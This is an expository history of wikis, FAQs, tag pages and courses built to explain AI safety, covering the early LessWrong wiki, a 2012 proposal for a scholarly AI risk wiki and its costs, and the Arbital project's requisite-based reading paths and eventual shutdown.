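# Wikis, FAQs and knowledge bases of AI safety concepts

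## The kinds of reference work and what they are for

AI safety is the field of research and policy that deals with the risks of artificial intelligence. Many people in it care most about existential risk, the chance that AI systems more capable than humans cause a catastrophe from which civilisation never recovers. Others also include the harms that present systems cause. AI alignment, a technical part of the field, is the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want, and keep trying if they become smarter than humans or gain great influence over human affairs.

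These definitions stay close to *What is AI safety?* and *Intro to AI safety* on AISafety.info, a website that answers newcomers' questions. Actual usage is looser. People sometimes treat the two terms as synonyms, and according to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), alignment has no universally accepted definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe AI system as one unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, and doesn't mention existential risk in its definition.

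Since 2009, people who work on AI safety have built wikis, lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs), ordered reading lists and courses to explain it. More recently, some have had language models, the programs behind chatbots, write the pages. All of these projects were started because newcomers could not easily find out what was already known in the field.

### Where the ideas were

Much of the early work on AI safety was not published in journals. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. He argued his case on mailing lists such as SL4 and later on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson started in 2006. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, his posts there provided the initial material for LessWrong, which became one of the field's main discussion sites. To find out whether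 someone had already answered an objection, a reader often had to know which comment thread to check.

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest count of where alignment writing was published. Its dataset contains 707 preprints (research papers posted online before or without journal review), 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site that opened in 2018, 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 other reports, 23 books and 582 wiki entries. Preprints made up less than an eighth of the roughly 6,060 items. That share somewhat understates what papers contributed, since a forum post may run to a few paragraphs and a newsletter summary restates work that appeared elsewhere. Still, anyone who searched only for papers, as one might in chemistry, would have missed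 most of the field's writing.

They would also have missed more of one kind of work than another. Kirchner and colleagues sorted the preprints and Forum posts into five clusters by the similarity of their titles and opening text. Work in the theoretical clusters, including the one on the conceptual foundations of alignment, tended to appear on the Forum, while applied work tended to appear in preprints. The number of articles per year also grew, from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. Kirchner and colleagues admit that their choice of five clusters was partly subjective and that the field had no agreed division into subfields, which makes it harder to organise a reference work on it.

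They attribute the disorder to researchers' choice to use whatever medium let them exchange ideas fastest, including half-public drafts and instant messages. Their examples include Ajeya Cotra's long draft report on when advanced AI might arrive and the chat conversations that MIRI published in late 2021.

Some material stayed private. The post *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* describes informal networks of researchers "passing google docs around", and its author doubts that such networks can safely grow much. Some researchers deliberately withhold certain results because they believe these would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a better wiki would not change that.

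### Research debt

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) names the burden that this way of working leaves behind. Somebody has to do the work of getting an idea from one head into another, which the essay calls interpretive labour. The explainer can do most of it, or can do the minimum and leave the audience to struggle. Research debt is the accumulation of interpretive labour that nobody has done. Bad prose is only one source of it. Often a few people hold a much better developed version of an idea than the public one, and everyone else has to reconstruct it.

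Reducing the debt can save a field more time than it takes. Suppose a writer spends 20 hours on a good explanation that saves each of 100 readers one hour. The field gains 80 hours overall. With 20 readers it breaks even, and with 12 it loses eight hours. Olah and Carter give a more lopsided example. More than 100,000 people read an average post on Olah's blog, so if he saves each of them one second, he saves about 30 hours in total.

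The case gets stronger when everybody in a group is both writer and reader. Let each of *N* researchers spend effort *a* on explaining their own work once, and effort *b* on understanding each colleague's work. Then each person carries a load of

*a* + *b*(*N* − 1),

which grows in step with the size of the group. Ten researchers who all try to follow one another have 90 acts of understanding to get through between them, and 100 researchers have 9,900. At some size people give up and specialise, and the field fragments. A better explanation raises *a* and lowers *b*, and the larger the group, the better that bargain becomes.

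The arithmetic holds only if readers find the explanation and it stays correct, and keeping a page on a fast-moving subject correct takes additional work every year. The writer also does the work for the readers' benefit. Olah and Carter think that many researchers would like to do this work, which they call distillation, but that it offers no career path and does not count as a research contribution.

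They also argue that neither a lone textbook writer nor less skilled non-experts can solve the problem. The textbook writer spreads their effort too thin to polish every idea. Non-experts fall short because a good explanation often changes the idea itself and may demand as much understanding as the original discovery. If they are right about non-experts, a wiki that depends on volunteers is at a disadvantage from the start. The essay draws on personal experience and offers no measurements, so its argument is better read as a prediction, which projects in the following years happened to test.

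People in AI safety adopted the vocabulary. The AI Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a page from 2020 that collects posts on explaining things well, quotes the essay at length. The AISafety.info team later hired small groups of editors for three months at a time to improve its answers, and called the program a Distillation Fellowship.

### Five forms

AI safety has five common forms of reference work. A wiki is a set of linked pages that many people can edit, with every past version kept. A tag page describes a concept and lists the forum posts that carry its label. An FAQ answers separate questions. A sequence is a set of posts or pages in a fixed order. A curriculum is a reading list divided into weeks or units, which people usually study in a group with a facilitator. The most useful distinctions between these forms are who may change the text, whether there is a reading order,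 and whether the reader or the author picks the question.

| Form | Who may change the text | Reading order | Who picks the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | Many people | None; links lead from page to page | The reader |
| Tag page | Many people, with site staff as referees | None; votes rank the posts | The reader picks the topic |
| FAQ | Editors, sometimes volunteers | None, or a suggested next question | The author drafts the questions and the reader chooses among them |
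| Sequence | Its author | Fixed | The author |
| Curriculum | The course organisers | Fixed by week or unit | The author, though readers raise their own questions in discussion |

A wiki suits someone who wants to know what an unfamiliar word in a post means. It is less useful to a complete beginner, who may not know what terms to look up. Wikis also tend to fill with stubs, which are unfinished pages of a sentence or two. Open editing makes pages easy to start, but nobody in particular is responsible for finishing them.

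A tag page explains a concept and collects the posts about it. LessWrong's *What's a Wikitag?* gives the example of functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice, which can have a single page instead of an explanatory page and a separate label for posts. The EA Wiki's *Tagging guidelines* describe the same two uses on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

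Votes determine which posts appear on a LessWrong tag page. According to the site's *Tagging FAQ*, applying a tag to a post counts as a vote that the tag is relevant, and the post keeps the tag as long as the votes add up to more than zero. Members with more karma, the site's reputation score, have stronger votes. If one member applies a tag with a vote worth 3 and two others vote against it with votes worth 2 each, the total is −1 and the post loses the tag. Anyone may also edit a tag's description, but the LessWrong team has the final say over which tags exist and what their descriptions contain.

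The team wanted people to keep reading the best posts on a subject, however old they were. A tag page's list has the advantage of growing as members write and label new posts, without an editor to commission them. But a reader given a list of 60 posts still has to do most of the work of interpreting them. A tag page reduces research debt only to the extent that someone has written a careful description at the top.

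An FAQ helps people who have a doubt but don't know the technical term for it, such as a sceptic who wonders why nobody could just switch a dangerous machine off. Its author has to guess what such people will ask, and the list of questions grows long. AISafety.info, which the video maker Rob Miles started, had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft when *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* was published. Its team wanted one resource to serve everyone from beginners to people ready to start research. A chatbot avoids the guessing by letting readers type any question. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages in a collection and a language model writes an answer from them.

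Sequences and curricula replace that freedom with a fixed order, which helps when one idea depends on another. A reader who does not know how training shapes a system's behaviour will get little from an argument about what training might fail to shape. A sequence's author can put the first explanation before the second and does not have to repeat it on every page. But a reader with one urgent question may have to wait until the fifth week for the answer. A curriculum adds deadlines, company and a facilitator who can notice misunderstandings. It also takes far more work per reader than a web page, since every new group needs somebody to run it.

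People who build reference works have often tried to combine the different kinds. Arbital, an explanation site that Yudkowsky advised, recorded what each page taught and what readers needed to know first, so that a wiki could have something like a reading order.

### Canon and concept drift

Whoever sets a reading order also decides what to leave out. When enough courses and lists choose the same works, those works become a canon, the texts that people in a field expect one another to have read. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is an example. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* points newcomers to older introductions but warns that some need updating, citing Bostrom's book because it has little on modern deep learning, the technique behind today's leading systems. A canon gives people common references and saves them from arguing every point again,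 but it can also keep a text in circulation after the technology has changed.

What people use a term to mean can also change over time, which is called concept drift. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of "the alignment problem", which writers first used for the problem of "pointing an AI in a direction". By 2022, "AI alignment research" had become the name of a whole field.

A tag's meaning can drift within a single reference work. The LessWrong team warns in its *Tagging FAQ* that many members will apply a tag without reading its description, so the tag may collect posts its creator never intended it to cover. The team advises choosing a name so explicit that nobody needs the description.

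Drift in meaning causes problems for both printed and editable works. A book from 2014 keeps its old definitions, and a newcomer may not notice that current researchers mean something else. Editors can update a wiki page, but then every old post that links to it leads readers to a definition its author did not have in mind. LessWrong also lets writers make a link that always displays a tag's latest name. One commenter on the FAQ thought "current name" meant the name at the time of linking, and used the option the wrong way round several times before finding out. Wikis keep all past versions, so a determined reader can check what a page contained on a given date, though few newcomers would think to look.

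### The cases in order

By the spring of 2022, three of these projects were large enough for Kirchner and colleagues to include in their collection, which took 227 entries from LessWrong's concept pages, 223 from Arbital and 132 from the Stampy wiki, the forerunner of AISafety.info. Language models have since made it much easier to produce pages in bulk. Longterm Wiki, one of the newer works, includes a language model's summary in the data behind its page *Stampy / AISafety.info*, last updated in February 2026. The table below gives the year each work opened to readers, except in the last row, which gives the period in which such wikis appeared.

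| Year | Work | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | First LessWrong wiki | Wiki |
| 2015 | Arbital | Wiki with a record of what each page teaches and requires |
| 2020 | LessWrong tag pages | Tag pages, many of them also wiki entries |
| 2021 | EA Forum wiki | Wiki entries that also serve as tags |
| 2021 onwards | The main courses, beginning with AGI Safety Fundamentals | Curriculum |
| 2023 | AISafety.info (soft launch) | FAQ, with a chatbot |
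| 2025 and 2026 | Wikis by language models, among them Longterm Wiki | Wiki |

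## The first LessWrong wiki and the 2012 plan for a scholarly AI risk wiki

LessWrong's members could post from 5 March 2009, and they had a wiki by 12 March, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. A member called badger first tried to build one with TiddlyWiki, a small program that soon proved too weak. Another member, ciphergoth, then set up the LessWrong Wiki on Wikia, a wiki hosting service. Wikia ran MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, which could display mathematical notation. In *Rationalist wiki, redux* (2009), ciphergoth called LessWrong "very likely impenetrable to the newcomer" and hoped that a collection of definitions and links would outlast the blog's daily discussion.

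One sceptic asked why a single page of links to the relevant posts and to Wikipedia wouldn't be enough. In reply, badger doubted that one page could hold all the links, since even people who had followed the blogs from the beginning found them hard to navigate.

The wiki moved off Wikia because of a problem with usernames. All Wikia sites shared one set of usernames, so a name registered on another wiki was unavailable. The blog user badger had to become BJR, and gjm could not use that name either. After learning this, ciphergoth concluded that LessWrong should host the wiki itself as soon as possible.

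### Short pages by design

On 22 April, Yudkowsky (2009) set out in *Proposal* what the wiki should contain. Each page would summarise one concept in no more than a screenful, then link to the posts that argued about it, with a sentence or two on why each was relevant. Original arguments would go in posts, where members could vote and comment on them. When writers mentioned a concept, they would link to its wiki page instead of an older post. His model was TV Tropes, a catalogue of storytelling devices whose readers tend to wander from one page to the next.

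One commenter noted that this would fix a weakness of blogs, where a post can link only to posts that already exist. If a post links to a wiki page, it becomes more useful as editors add links to newer posts on that page, without anyone editing the original post.

Others wanted the wiki to hold more than summaries. Vladimir Nesov thought it should gradually turn the content of posts into full articles, with the short version at the top. A member called thomblake argued that a post should not change after people had commented on it, while a wiki page could keep improving, so the best statement of a standard argument belonged on the wiki. Yudkowsky kept to his plan. When a volunteer offered to generate a page for every post automatically, he asked for pages on concepts only and objected that the extra pages would lead people to spend more time on the wiki and less on the blog.

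The wiki and its pages moved from Wikia to wiki.lesswrong.com soon afterwards. It ran on its own copy of MediaWiki, separate from the blog's software, so members had to create a new account to edit, even if they already had one on the blog or at Wikia. Yudkowsky had wanted shared accounts and a minimum karma for editors, but the site had too few programmers to build these features.

At the launch, one member called the wiki "desperately lacking" because it was almost all stubs. Another thought many people's spare effort would do more good there than in further posts and comments, but saw why they might not contribute, since editing the wiki, unlike commenting, was not sociable and earned no karma. The suggested remedy was for editors to announce their changes in a comment on the blog, which other members could vote up. Also at the launch, a member compared posts to journal articles and said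 the wiki ought to be the textbook. Someone else replied that LessWrong just needed better scholarship in the posts, including review articles and tutorials.

The textbook comparison didn't fit the wiki's rules, because a textbook explains things at length and Yudkowsky had asked for a screenful of text and some links. So part of what looked like neglect was policy, and it left readers who followed the links to do most of the interpretation themselves. The rules also kept newer ideas off the wiki. To deserve a page, a concept had to appear in at least one promoted post (one chosen for the front page), and a later post had to refer to it. Anyone with something newer to explain was told to do it on the blog.

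### Muehlhauser's proposal

In May 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director of the Singularity Institute, proposed a very different kind of wiki. *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (2012) took as its starting point Scholarpedia, an encyclopedia that experts write and maintain. The new wiki would also run on MediaWiki, but only authors chosen by the editors could create or change pages, and each subject would have an expert curator. The institute's researchers would be the first editors. Instead of going through formal peer review, authors would keep revising their articles in response to experts' comments. They would write for educated general readers, at about the level of *Scientific American*.

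Most of the articles would contain research that nobody had published even in a blog comment. According to Muehlhauser, most of what people had worked out about AI risk was still in the heads and private documents of a few researchers, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. To learn everything then known, a person had to read several books, hundreds of articles and posts and the archives of several forums, fill in the missing steps, and then talk to those researchers for dozens of hours. He described talented mathematicians who told the institute that parts of its case made no sense. Staff would agree, explain that four of the 55 pieces of the argument had never been written up, and talk them through it.

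Much of the case for a wiki was that readers had many different objections to arguments about AI risk, which a linear article handles poorly. The philosopher David Chalmers had published a 65-page article on the subject in 2010, and Muehlhauser thought that even an article of that length could answer only a tiny fraction of the objections that seemed obvious to one reader or another. One reader might doubt that advanced AI would arrive soon. Another might accept that and the orthogonality thesis (the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal), yet suppose that people could keep such a system safely confined. A third might see no reason to prefer human values to a machine's. A modular article would let each of them go straight to the premise they doubt, instead of making all three read the same pages in the same order. Arbital later attempted something similar with more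 elaborate software.

He listed about 110 example articles, including ones on people (Nick Bostrom), technical ideas (logical uncertainty), arguments (the evolutionary argument for human-level AI) and background subjects (game theory). He did not assume that the finished analysis would support all of the institute's specific positions, but he was "pretty sure" that it would recommend considerable concern about AI risk. Because he expected this conclusion before the research was written, a sceptic would have had reason to wonder how the editors would treat contrary findings. One commenter proposed a companion question-and-answer site, partly because visitors might ask where the people who disagreed were.

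### The cost

Muehlhauser gave rough figures for a wiki with all of those articles:

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 1,920 hours | $48,000 |
| Remote researchers and writers | $16,000 a month for 24 months | $384,000 |
| Design, development and hosting | | $30,000 |
| Total | | $462,000 |

The post describes the staff time as 80 hours a week for 24 months. This is a mistake, as one commenter pointed out, because 1,920 hours over 24 months is 80 hours a month. The dollar figure also matches 80 hours a month, at $25 an hour. Eighty hours a week would have been about 8,300 hours and cost $208,000, raising the total to roughly $622,000.

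More than four fifths of the money was for remote writers. The whole budget comes to about $4,200 for each of the 110 articles. If the remote writers had also cost $25 an hour, the writing budget would have bought about 140 hours of work per article. In MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), Muehlhauser put a typical in-depth blog post at between 10 and 60 hours. The budget makes sense for original research with references, but would have been extravagant for summaries of existing posts.

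The commenters argued mostly about the smallest item. One calculated that hosting at $500 a month would still leave $18,000, or 720 hours at staff rates, to set up a fairly simple site. Another replied that even a website for a 100-member gaming club often needs three or four administrators working five hours a week each. The member gwern, who looked after the existing LessWrong wiki, spent 5 to 15 minutes a day on spam and legitimate users blocked by the automatic filters, and did not try to review ordinary edits.

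Nobody raised the larger problem that the figures stop after 24 months and include nothing for updating the articles after that.

### Objections and replies

Wei Dai, a member known for his work on decision theory, wanted the institute to spend the money in other ways. He thought it should first write down its unpublished ideas, as briefly and completely as possible, in posts or papers. He also suggested improving the existing LessWrong wiki page by page and trying to turn AI risk into a proper academic discipline. He had noticed that Muehlhauser tended to begin a series by carefully laying out the basics and then run out of energy before the interesting part, and he did not want the institute to repeat this on a larger scale. Muehlhauser replied that all three suggestions were already in the works.

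Another commenter warned that the internet is full of abandoned wikis and asked why, after the first burst of effort, anybody would spend an hour revising a page instead of doing something else. Muehlhauser answered that he planned to pay people. "I have no hope of doing this entirely with volunteers," he wrote. He had six to eight productive volunteers, but he had learned that he could tell almost nothing from an excited email offering help about whether the sender would do any work.

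Stuart Armstrong ran a private wiki for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and by his own account it had not been a great success. He thought a public wiki would be an embarrassment without somebody who knew how to keep contributors involved. Muehlhauser blamed the Oxford wiki's troubles on its small budget, but when asked whether he could turn money into sustained activity, he admitted that he was not completely confident. Armstrong preferred a cheaper plan, with at most a dozen well-maintained pages on the core arguments and links to more advanced material.

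One commenter also suggested combining the two wikis. The institute would write on the LessWrong wiki first, then copy the material to a wiki of its own once there was enough of it. The commenter reasoned that the LessWrong wiki already existed and needed no further setup, but that the institute would want the final say over its own case, which would be hard to claim over pages that belonged to a whole community. If staff removed a criticism they thought silly from the page on Yudkowsky, for example, other members might read more into the removal than the institute intended.

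### What got written

The institute carried out the first half of that plan. Three people were already adding the missing articles to the LessWrong wiki when Muehlhauser discussed his proposal in May. In November the project's manager reported the results in *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012) and described them as preparation for the more ambitious wiki. The manager thanked eleven people: Alex Altair, Adam Bales, Caleb Bell, Pedro Chaves, Joshua Fox, Steven Kaas, João Lourenço, Patrick Rhodes, Costanza Riccioli, Daniel Trenor and Armstrong. They had concentrated on content, and the manager hoped other members would tidy the grammar and style.

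The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reported more than 120 updated pages and named 45. Some covered the core of the institute's case, such as intelligence explosion, the orthogonality thesis, value learning and AI takeoff. Others were odder, including "AGI Sputnik moment" and "subgoal stomp". About 40 of the 45 had been on Muehlhauser's list in May.

Volunteers then did better than his remark about them suggests. Someone posted a wish list of twelve further articles under the November report, from the doomsday argument to imagination inflation. AlexMennen wrote seven of them and D_Malik wrote one. These were short pages on an open wiki, though, so they don't show that unpaid members would have written a hundred scholarly ones.

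### The wiki that nobody built

The scholarly wiki never appeared. In July 2012, MIRI (2012) did not list it among its plans for the coming year, and only referred donors to the series of posts that contained the proposal. The plans in MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012) also left out the wiki, though they included ebooks, research papers and a team to work on Friendly AI, the institute's term for a self-improving AI with humane values. The target for that fundraiser was $230,000, slightly less than the $231,000 that a single year of the wiki would have cost.

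In April 2013 the renamed institute said it had decided to invest little in expository research, its term for work that clarifies and brings together what researchers already know (MIRI 2013). It doubted that the additional expository work it could easily buy would be worth much, given the papers already available and two forthcoming works, a survey article by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy and a book by Bostrom. It would concentrate on mathematics instead. A workshop cost about $5,000, and mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they cared about AI risk. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft result within hours of its posting.

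MIRI did not mention the wiki when it gave these reasons, so it is only an inference that they explain what happened to it. They are also in tension with another passage in the same plan, which says that newcomers to AI strategy research struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis had never been clearly written up. Less than a year later, Muehlhauser had partly changed his mind. Looking back on 2013, he judged that explaining finished work tended to be worth more per unit of effort than new strategic research, and that MIRI and its collaborators at Oxford still had an unusually large backlog to explain. His plans for 2014 again did not include a wiki, but they did include more interviews with experts, short descriptions of possible research projects and a reading guide to Bostrom's book.

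The LessWrong wiki continued but drew little attention. It eventually accepted the same login as the blog, which removed one of the obstacles from 2009. A history page on the AI Alignment Forum describes it as having "low traction" by 2016, when LessWrong as a whole was far less active than before. The wiki had 564 articles by the final count on its archived front page, and LessWrong replaced them with its new tag and wiki pages in 2020. Years after the proposal, a newcomer who believed the LessWrong wiki was dead found *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, asked why nobody had built the wiki it proposed, and considered starting one.

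## Arbital, 2015 to 2017

Arbital was a website for explaining difficult ideas. Yudkowsky and the programmer Alexei Andreev started it in January 2015, and by early 2018 Andreev was shutting down the company behind it. Like Muehlhauser, they wanted readers to go straight to the part of a subject they didn't yet understand. Muehlhauser had planned to pay writers, but Arbital's founders put their effort into software and hoped volunteers would write the pages.

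The fullest account of the project is *Arbital postmortem* (2018) by Andreev, one of its founders. He warns that the opinions are his own and that his dates are imprecise, since most of the events had happened at least a year earlier. Yudkowsky and the two later team members, Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar, reviewed the text before Andreev posted it.

### The plan

Yudkowsky first described the idea to Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into earlier attempts to organise knowledge with software, found a "huge graveyard" of them, and declined. He changed his mind in January, after failing to find a startup idea of his own. He reasoned that Yudkowsky had a good track record and that, at worst, the tool would be useful only to Yudkowsky.

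Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote all the code. It took Andreev until the summer to understand the whole plan, which had five parts. The team would work on them roughly one after another, with some overlap.

| Part | What it had to do |
|---|---|
| Explanations | Improve on Wikipedia, with one concept to a page and a reading order made for each reader |
| Debate | Support blogging and comments, and keep the discussion of each subject in one place |
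| Notifications | Tell readers about new comments and articles, and writers about proposed edits |
| Rating | Work out which pages and comments are good, even when people try to game the system |
| Karma | Score the users, and decide what a score allows them to do and whether it counts in other subjects |

Andreev thought Arbital might become the next Wikipedia if explanations went well, and that a good rating system could replace the business review site Yelp. Late in 2015 Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document on what Arbital was and why the world needed it. For a long time nobody had a good short explanation of Arbital, which made it hard to interest other people or to decide which feature to build next.

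The surviving Arbital page *Solving online explanations*, which Arbital's index credits to Yudkowsky, makes the case more briefly. Someone who looks up a concept online has no easy way to find the explanation that suits them. If a page uses a word they don't know, they have to click on the link blindly, and then they have the same problem with the next page. He argued that the only systematic solution so far was a series of college courses, with textbooks that assume the student has finished all the earlier courses.

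### How requisites worked

Arbital's documentation defined a requisite as the site's unit of knowledge, and any page could serve as one. Authors recorded which requisites a page taught and which ones its readers needed beforehand. For each reader, the software stored every requisite as "not known", "known" or "wanted". All requisites started as "not known", and readers answered questionnaires on the site to indicate which ones they wanted.

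Arbital gave authors a description of how the software turned these records into a reading path:

1. List the requisites that the reader wants to learn.
2. Remove any that the reader already knows.
3. For each one left, find a page that teaches it and add that page to the path.
4. Take the requirements of the pages just added and repeat from step 2.
5. Sort the pages so that every requisite comes before the pages that require it.

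When several pages taught the same thing, the software used a scoring formula to choose between them. Other things being equal, it chose the page with the fewest requirements. If two pages each required the other, it broke the loop arbitrarily. Authors could overrule the software. Andreev (2016), in *Creating a /learn/ link*, explained how to force a particular page into a path, or to include a subject only for readers who wanted it.

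Suppose Omar and Nina both want to learn Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. The page that teaches the rule requires knowledge of odds, which Omar has and Nina lacks. The software builds both paths starting from that page. Omar already meets the requirement, so his path is one page long. For Nina, the software has to add a page on odds. One candidate is Yudkowsky and Andreev's *Odds: Technical explanation* (2016), but that page requires Math 2, one of the levels by which Arbital graded readers' mathematics. The software instead picks So8res and Yudkowsky's *Odds: Introduction*, which starts with a bag of marbles. If the bag holds twice as many blue marbles as red ones, the odds of drawing a blue one are 2 : 1. Nina reads this page before the one on Bayes' rule. If Omar is rusty, he can open So8res and Yudkowsky's *Odds: Refresher*, a quicker version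 for people who already know the subject.

Both of them then arrive at the formula in Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016):

prior odds × relative likelihoods = posterior odds.

In the page's example, one patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds are 1 : 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the relative likelihoods are 3 : 1. Multiplying term by term gives (1 : 4) × (3 : 1) = (3 : 4). A patient who tests positive therefore has a 3/7 (about 43%) chance of being sick. Without the extra page, Nina might well misread 3 : 4 as 75%.

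Arbital's *Bayes' rule: Guide* opened with a multiple-choice question about how much readers wanted to learn and how fast, but did not include one about whether they understood odds.

| What the reader wanted | Pages in the path |
|---|---|
| The basics, quickly, with algebra | 1 |
| A basic understanding of theory and practice | 3 |
| The basics, and why people consider the rule so important | 8 |
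| Everything | 12 |

Authors could also write a sentence that appeared only if the reader's path included some other page. At one point in Yudkowsky's introduction, readers on the 12-page path saw "More on this later", because a page on the subject was still to come, while readers on the three-page path saw a link instead. Arbital advertised that people who couldn't read logic would see words in place of formulas. Some pages also had lenses, which were alternative versions on the same subject. Arbital's example was a page on derivatives that used limits and formal notation, with a lens that used tangents and plenty of pictures.

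All of this depended on authors marking the right requisites, and they often made mistakes. A reader of the introduction complained that it never explained what odds were and that he was "wildly guessing" from the context. Under Yudkowsky's *Bayes' rule: Odds form* (2016), another reader reported that the site had asked whether he'd learnt the concept "odds ratio", though the page discussed only odds. The guide's last page on Arbital still opens with a writer's note that it marks the wrong requisite.

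Andreev thought the team had worked on requisites for far too long. Yudkowsky was never satisfied with them, and the team spent its time trying to make about 30 pages fit together perfectly. Andreev thought that having more pages and more writers would have resolved many of the internal arguments.

The team also couldn't tell how much the requisites helped. Plenty of people loved the Bayes guide, but that might have been because Yudkowsky wrote it. Andreev mentions several months of changes meant to keep people reading, but no comparison with the same text in a fixed order. *Back to Basics* (2018), a blog post by an outside admirer, praised the way the guide adapted to a reader's experience. It also praised the diagrams and the habit of explaining an idea several times, which a textbook could do equally well.

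### Mathematics without enough writers

At the end of 2015, Andreev opened a private test version to MIRI's staff. He hoped someone besides Yudkowsky would finally use the site, but no one else there did for many months. Rogstad and Zolayvar joined around April 2016, and the team made mathematics its main subject.

The Arbital team still wanted most to explain AI safety, but they believed that a site about AI safety alone, with most of its pages by Yudkowsky, would never gain general use or wide acceptance. They expected intuitive explanations of mathematics to appeal to many more people, and they thought a site those people respected would be a better home for pages on AI.

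Almost everyone the Arbital team asked liked the idea. The team invited people to contribute, held a writing party and ran a group chat on Slack, with help from Eric Bruylant, who had experience with Wikipedia's community. Yudkowsky wrote the Bayes guide to show what the site could do, and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote one on logarithms. At the peak, about a dozen regular users were writing a few pages every week.

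Andreev remembered between 50 and 200 readers a day. Most came from Yudkowsky's older introduction, *Bayes’ Theorem*, which by then had a notice at the top urging people to read the Arbital guide instead. Even at the upper end of his range, fewer than 100 people a day arrived any other way, so someone who wrote a good page on another piece of mathematics could not expect many of them to read it. Andreev saw that he needed to attract writers and readers at the same time, since writers wanted readers and readers wanted good pages. He had also learnt that almost nobody would spend the time to write the intuitive explanations that nearly everybody wanted to read.

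In August 2016 Arbital raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom trusted Yudkowsky more than they knew Andreev. That was about two thirds of what Muehlhauser had wanted for his scholarly wiki, but he would have spent most of his money on writers. Arbital had three full-time programmers, and Andreev mentions no paid writers.

### Claims, and the end of the company

Around the time the money arrived, the team stopped taking direction from Yudkowsky. They had been getting stuck whenever he was away because they couldn't predict what he would want next, and he often overruled them when they tried something their own way. They would now make the decisions and ask for his advice on specific points. After about a month of deliberation they gave up on mathematics and turned to the second part of the plan, debate.

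The new design was based on claims, which were pages that each stated a single proposition. Users voted on a claim by giving a probability or marking how far they agreed. The team's announcement, for example, had the claim "Arbital norms should encourage nitpicking" attached to it. Bloggers would write on Arbital, create claims for the points they disputed and reuse claims that others had already made. The votes would then show where most people agreed and where they didn't, however many posts had discussed the question.

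In December 2016, when LessWrong was in decline and its members were looking for somewhere else to talk, alexei and Eric B offered Arbital in *Arbital as single conversational locus*. They had enough money for at least a year, and their best guess was that LessWrong would eventually become an archive, with Arbital as its official replacement. In his own, more cautious plan on Arbital, Bruylant said that replacing LessWrong was not an explicit goal.

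Both texts proposed admitting only a few members at a time to the main discussion area, though anyone could publish their own pages. The team feared what internet users call Eternal September, in which newcomers arrive faster than they can pick up a community's standards. The policy was odd for a site that had just run out of writers, though there was a case for it. It also makes the number of people who took part a poor guide to how many would have done so if they could.

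Early in 2017 Andreev burnt out and spent a month playing video games. He came back convinced that most people around LessWrong would not put serious effort into improving online debate, however much they wanted it to be better. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to carry on, but Andreev wanted to build a better tool for blogging, which people already did. They considered running both projects side by side, but Rogstad and Zolayvar eventually left. Anna Salamon, an adviser to the company, mediated.

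Andreev spent the rest of the year on Arbital 2.0, which he described as Tumblr for mathematicians. Each user could run several channels on different subjects, and readers would subscribe only to the ones they liked. He wrote to more than 100 mathematics bloggers, who had few good platforms for displaying formulas, and received a good number of enthusiastic replies. But from the summer on, he often sat down to code and found he couldn't. He stopped when the software was about 70% finished.

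The company's software passed to MIRI, and LessWrong imported the site's pages in 2025. When he wrote the postmortem, Andreev thought AI safety had become respectable enough that such a project no longer needed to start with mathematics. If he worked on one again, he would build a site where Yudkowsky and others could explain AI safety.

### Why so few people wrote

Arbital had too few writers, but the people who discussed its postmortem disagreed about why. One of them, whom a reply appears to identify as Qiaochu_Yuan, had been invited to write about mathematics in 2016 and had made only a handful of small edits. This commenter found it almost too easy to write answers on Math.StackExchange, a site for mathematical questions, because the person asking chooses the topic, the writer can address that person's particular confusion, and thanks and votes follow quickly. An Arbital author had to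 pick a subject, imagine the readers and expect little credit.

Qiaochu_Yuan also disliked writing in modules. An author who contributed a few pages to a sequence had to rely on other people's explanations and fit in with their framing. One who wrote the whole sequence had to keep track of what an imaginary reader would have learned from all the previous pages. Explaining logarithms to Alice, then to Bob, then to Charlie would have felt quite different. If other mathematicians felt the same way, requisites made the site easier to read but harder to write for. Andreev agreed that modular explanations are very hard to write, and doubly hard when they have to form a coherent sequence.

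Andreev took this as further evidence that collaborative explanation doesn't easily work. Someone replied that Wikipedia has many of the same problems and works anyway. Its authors also choose their own topics, write for strangers and get little public credit. Andreev answered that a Wikipedia page is easier to start or add to, whereas an Arbital page had to teach.

A founding member of the Czech branch of Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, had a different answer. In his experience, a dedicated group of volunteers writes the encyclopedia, and they keep going because of the company of other editors, feedback on their work and the chance to gain responsibility and power. He saw almost no sign that Arbital had thought about these motives. Andreev pointed to Bruylant's part-time work on guidelines and the Slack channel, but largely accepted the criticism. Wikipedia's success shows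 that people will write reference works for free, but not that they would write lessons that have to fit together in a fixed order, which very few Wikipedia articles do.

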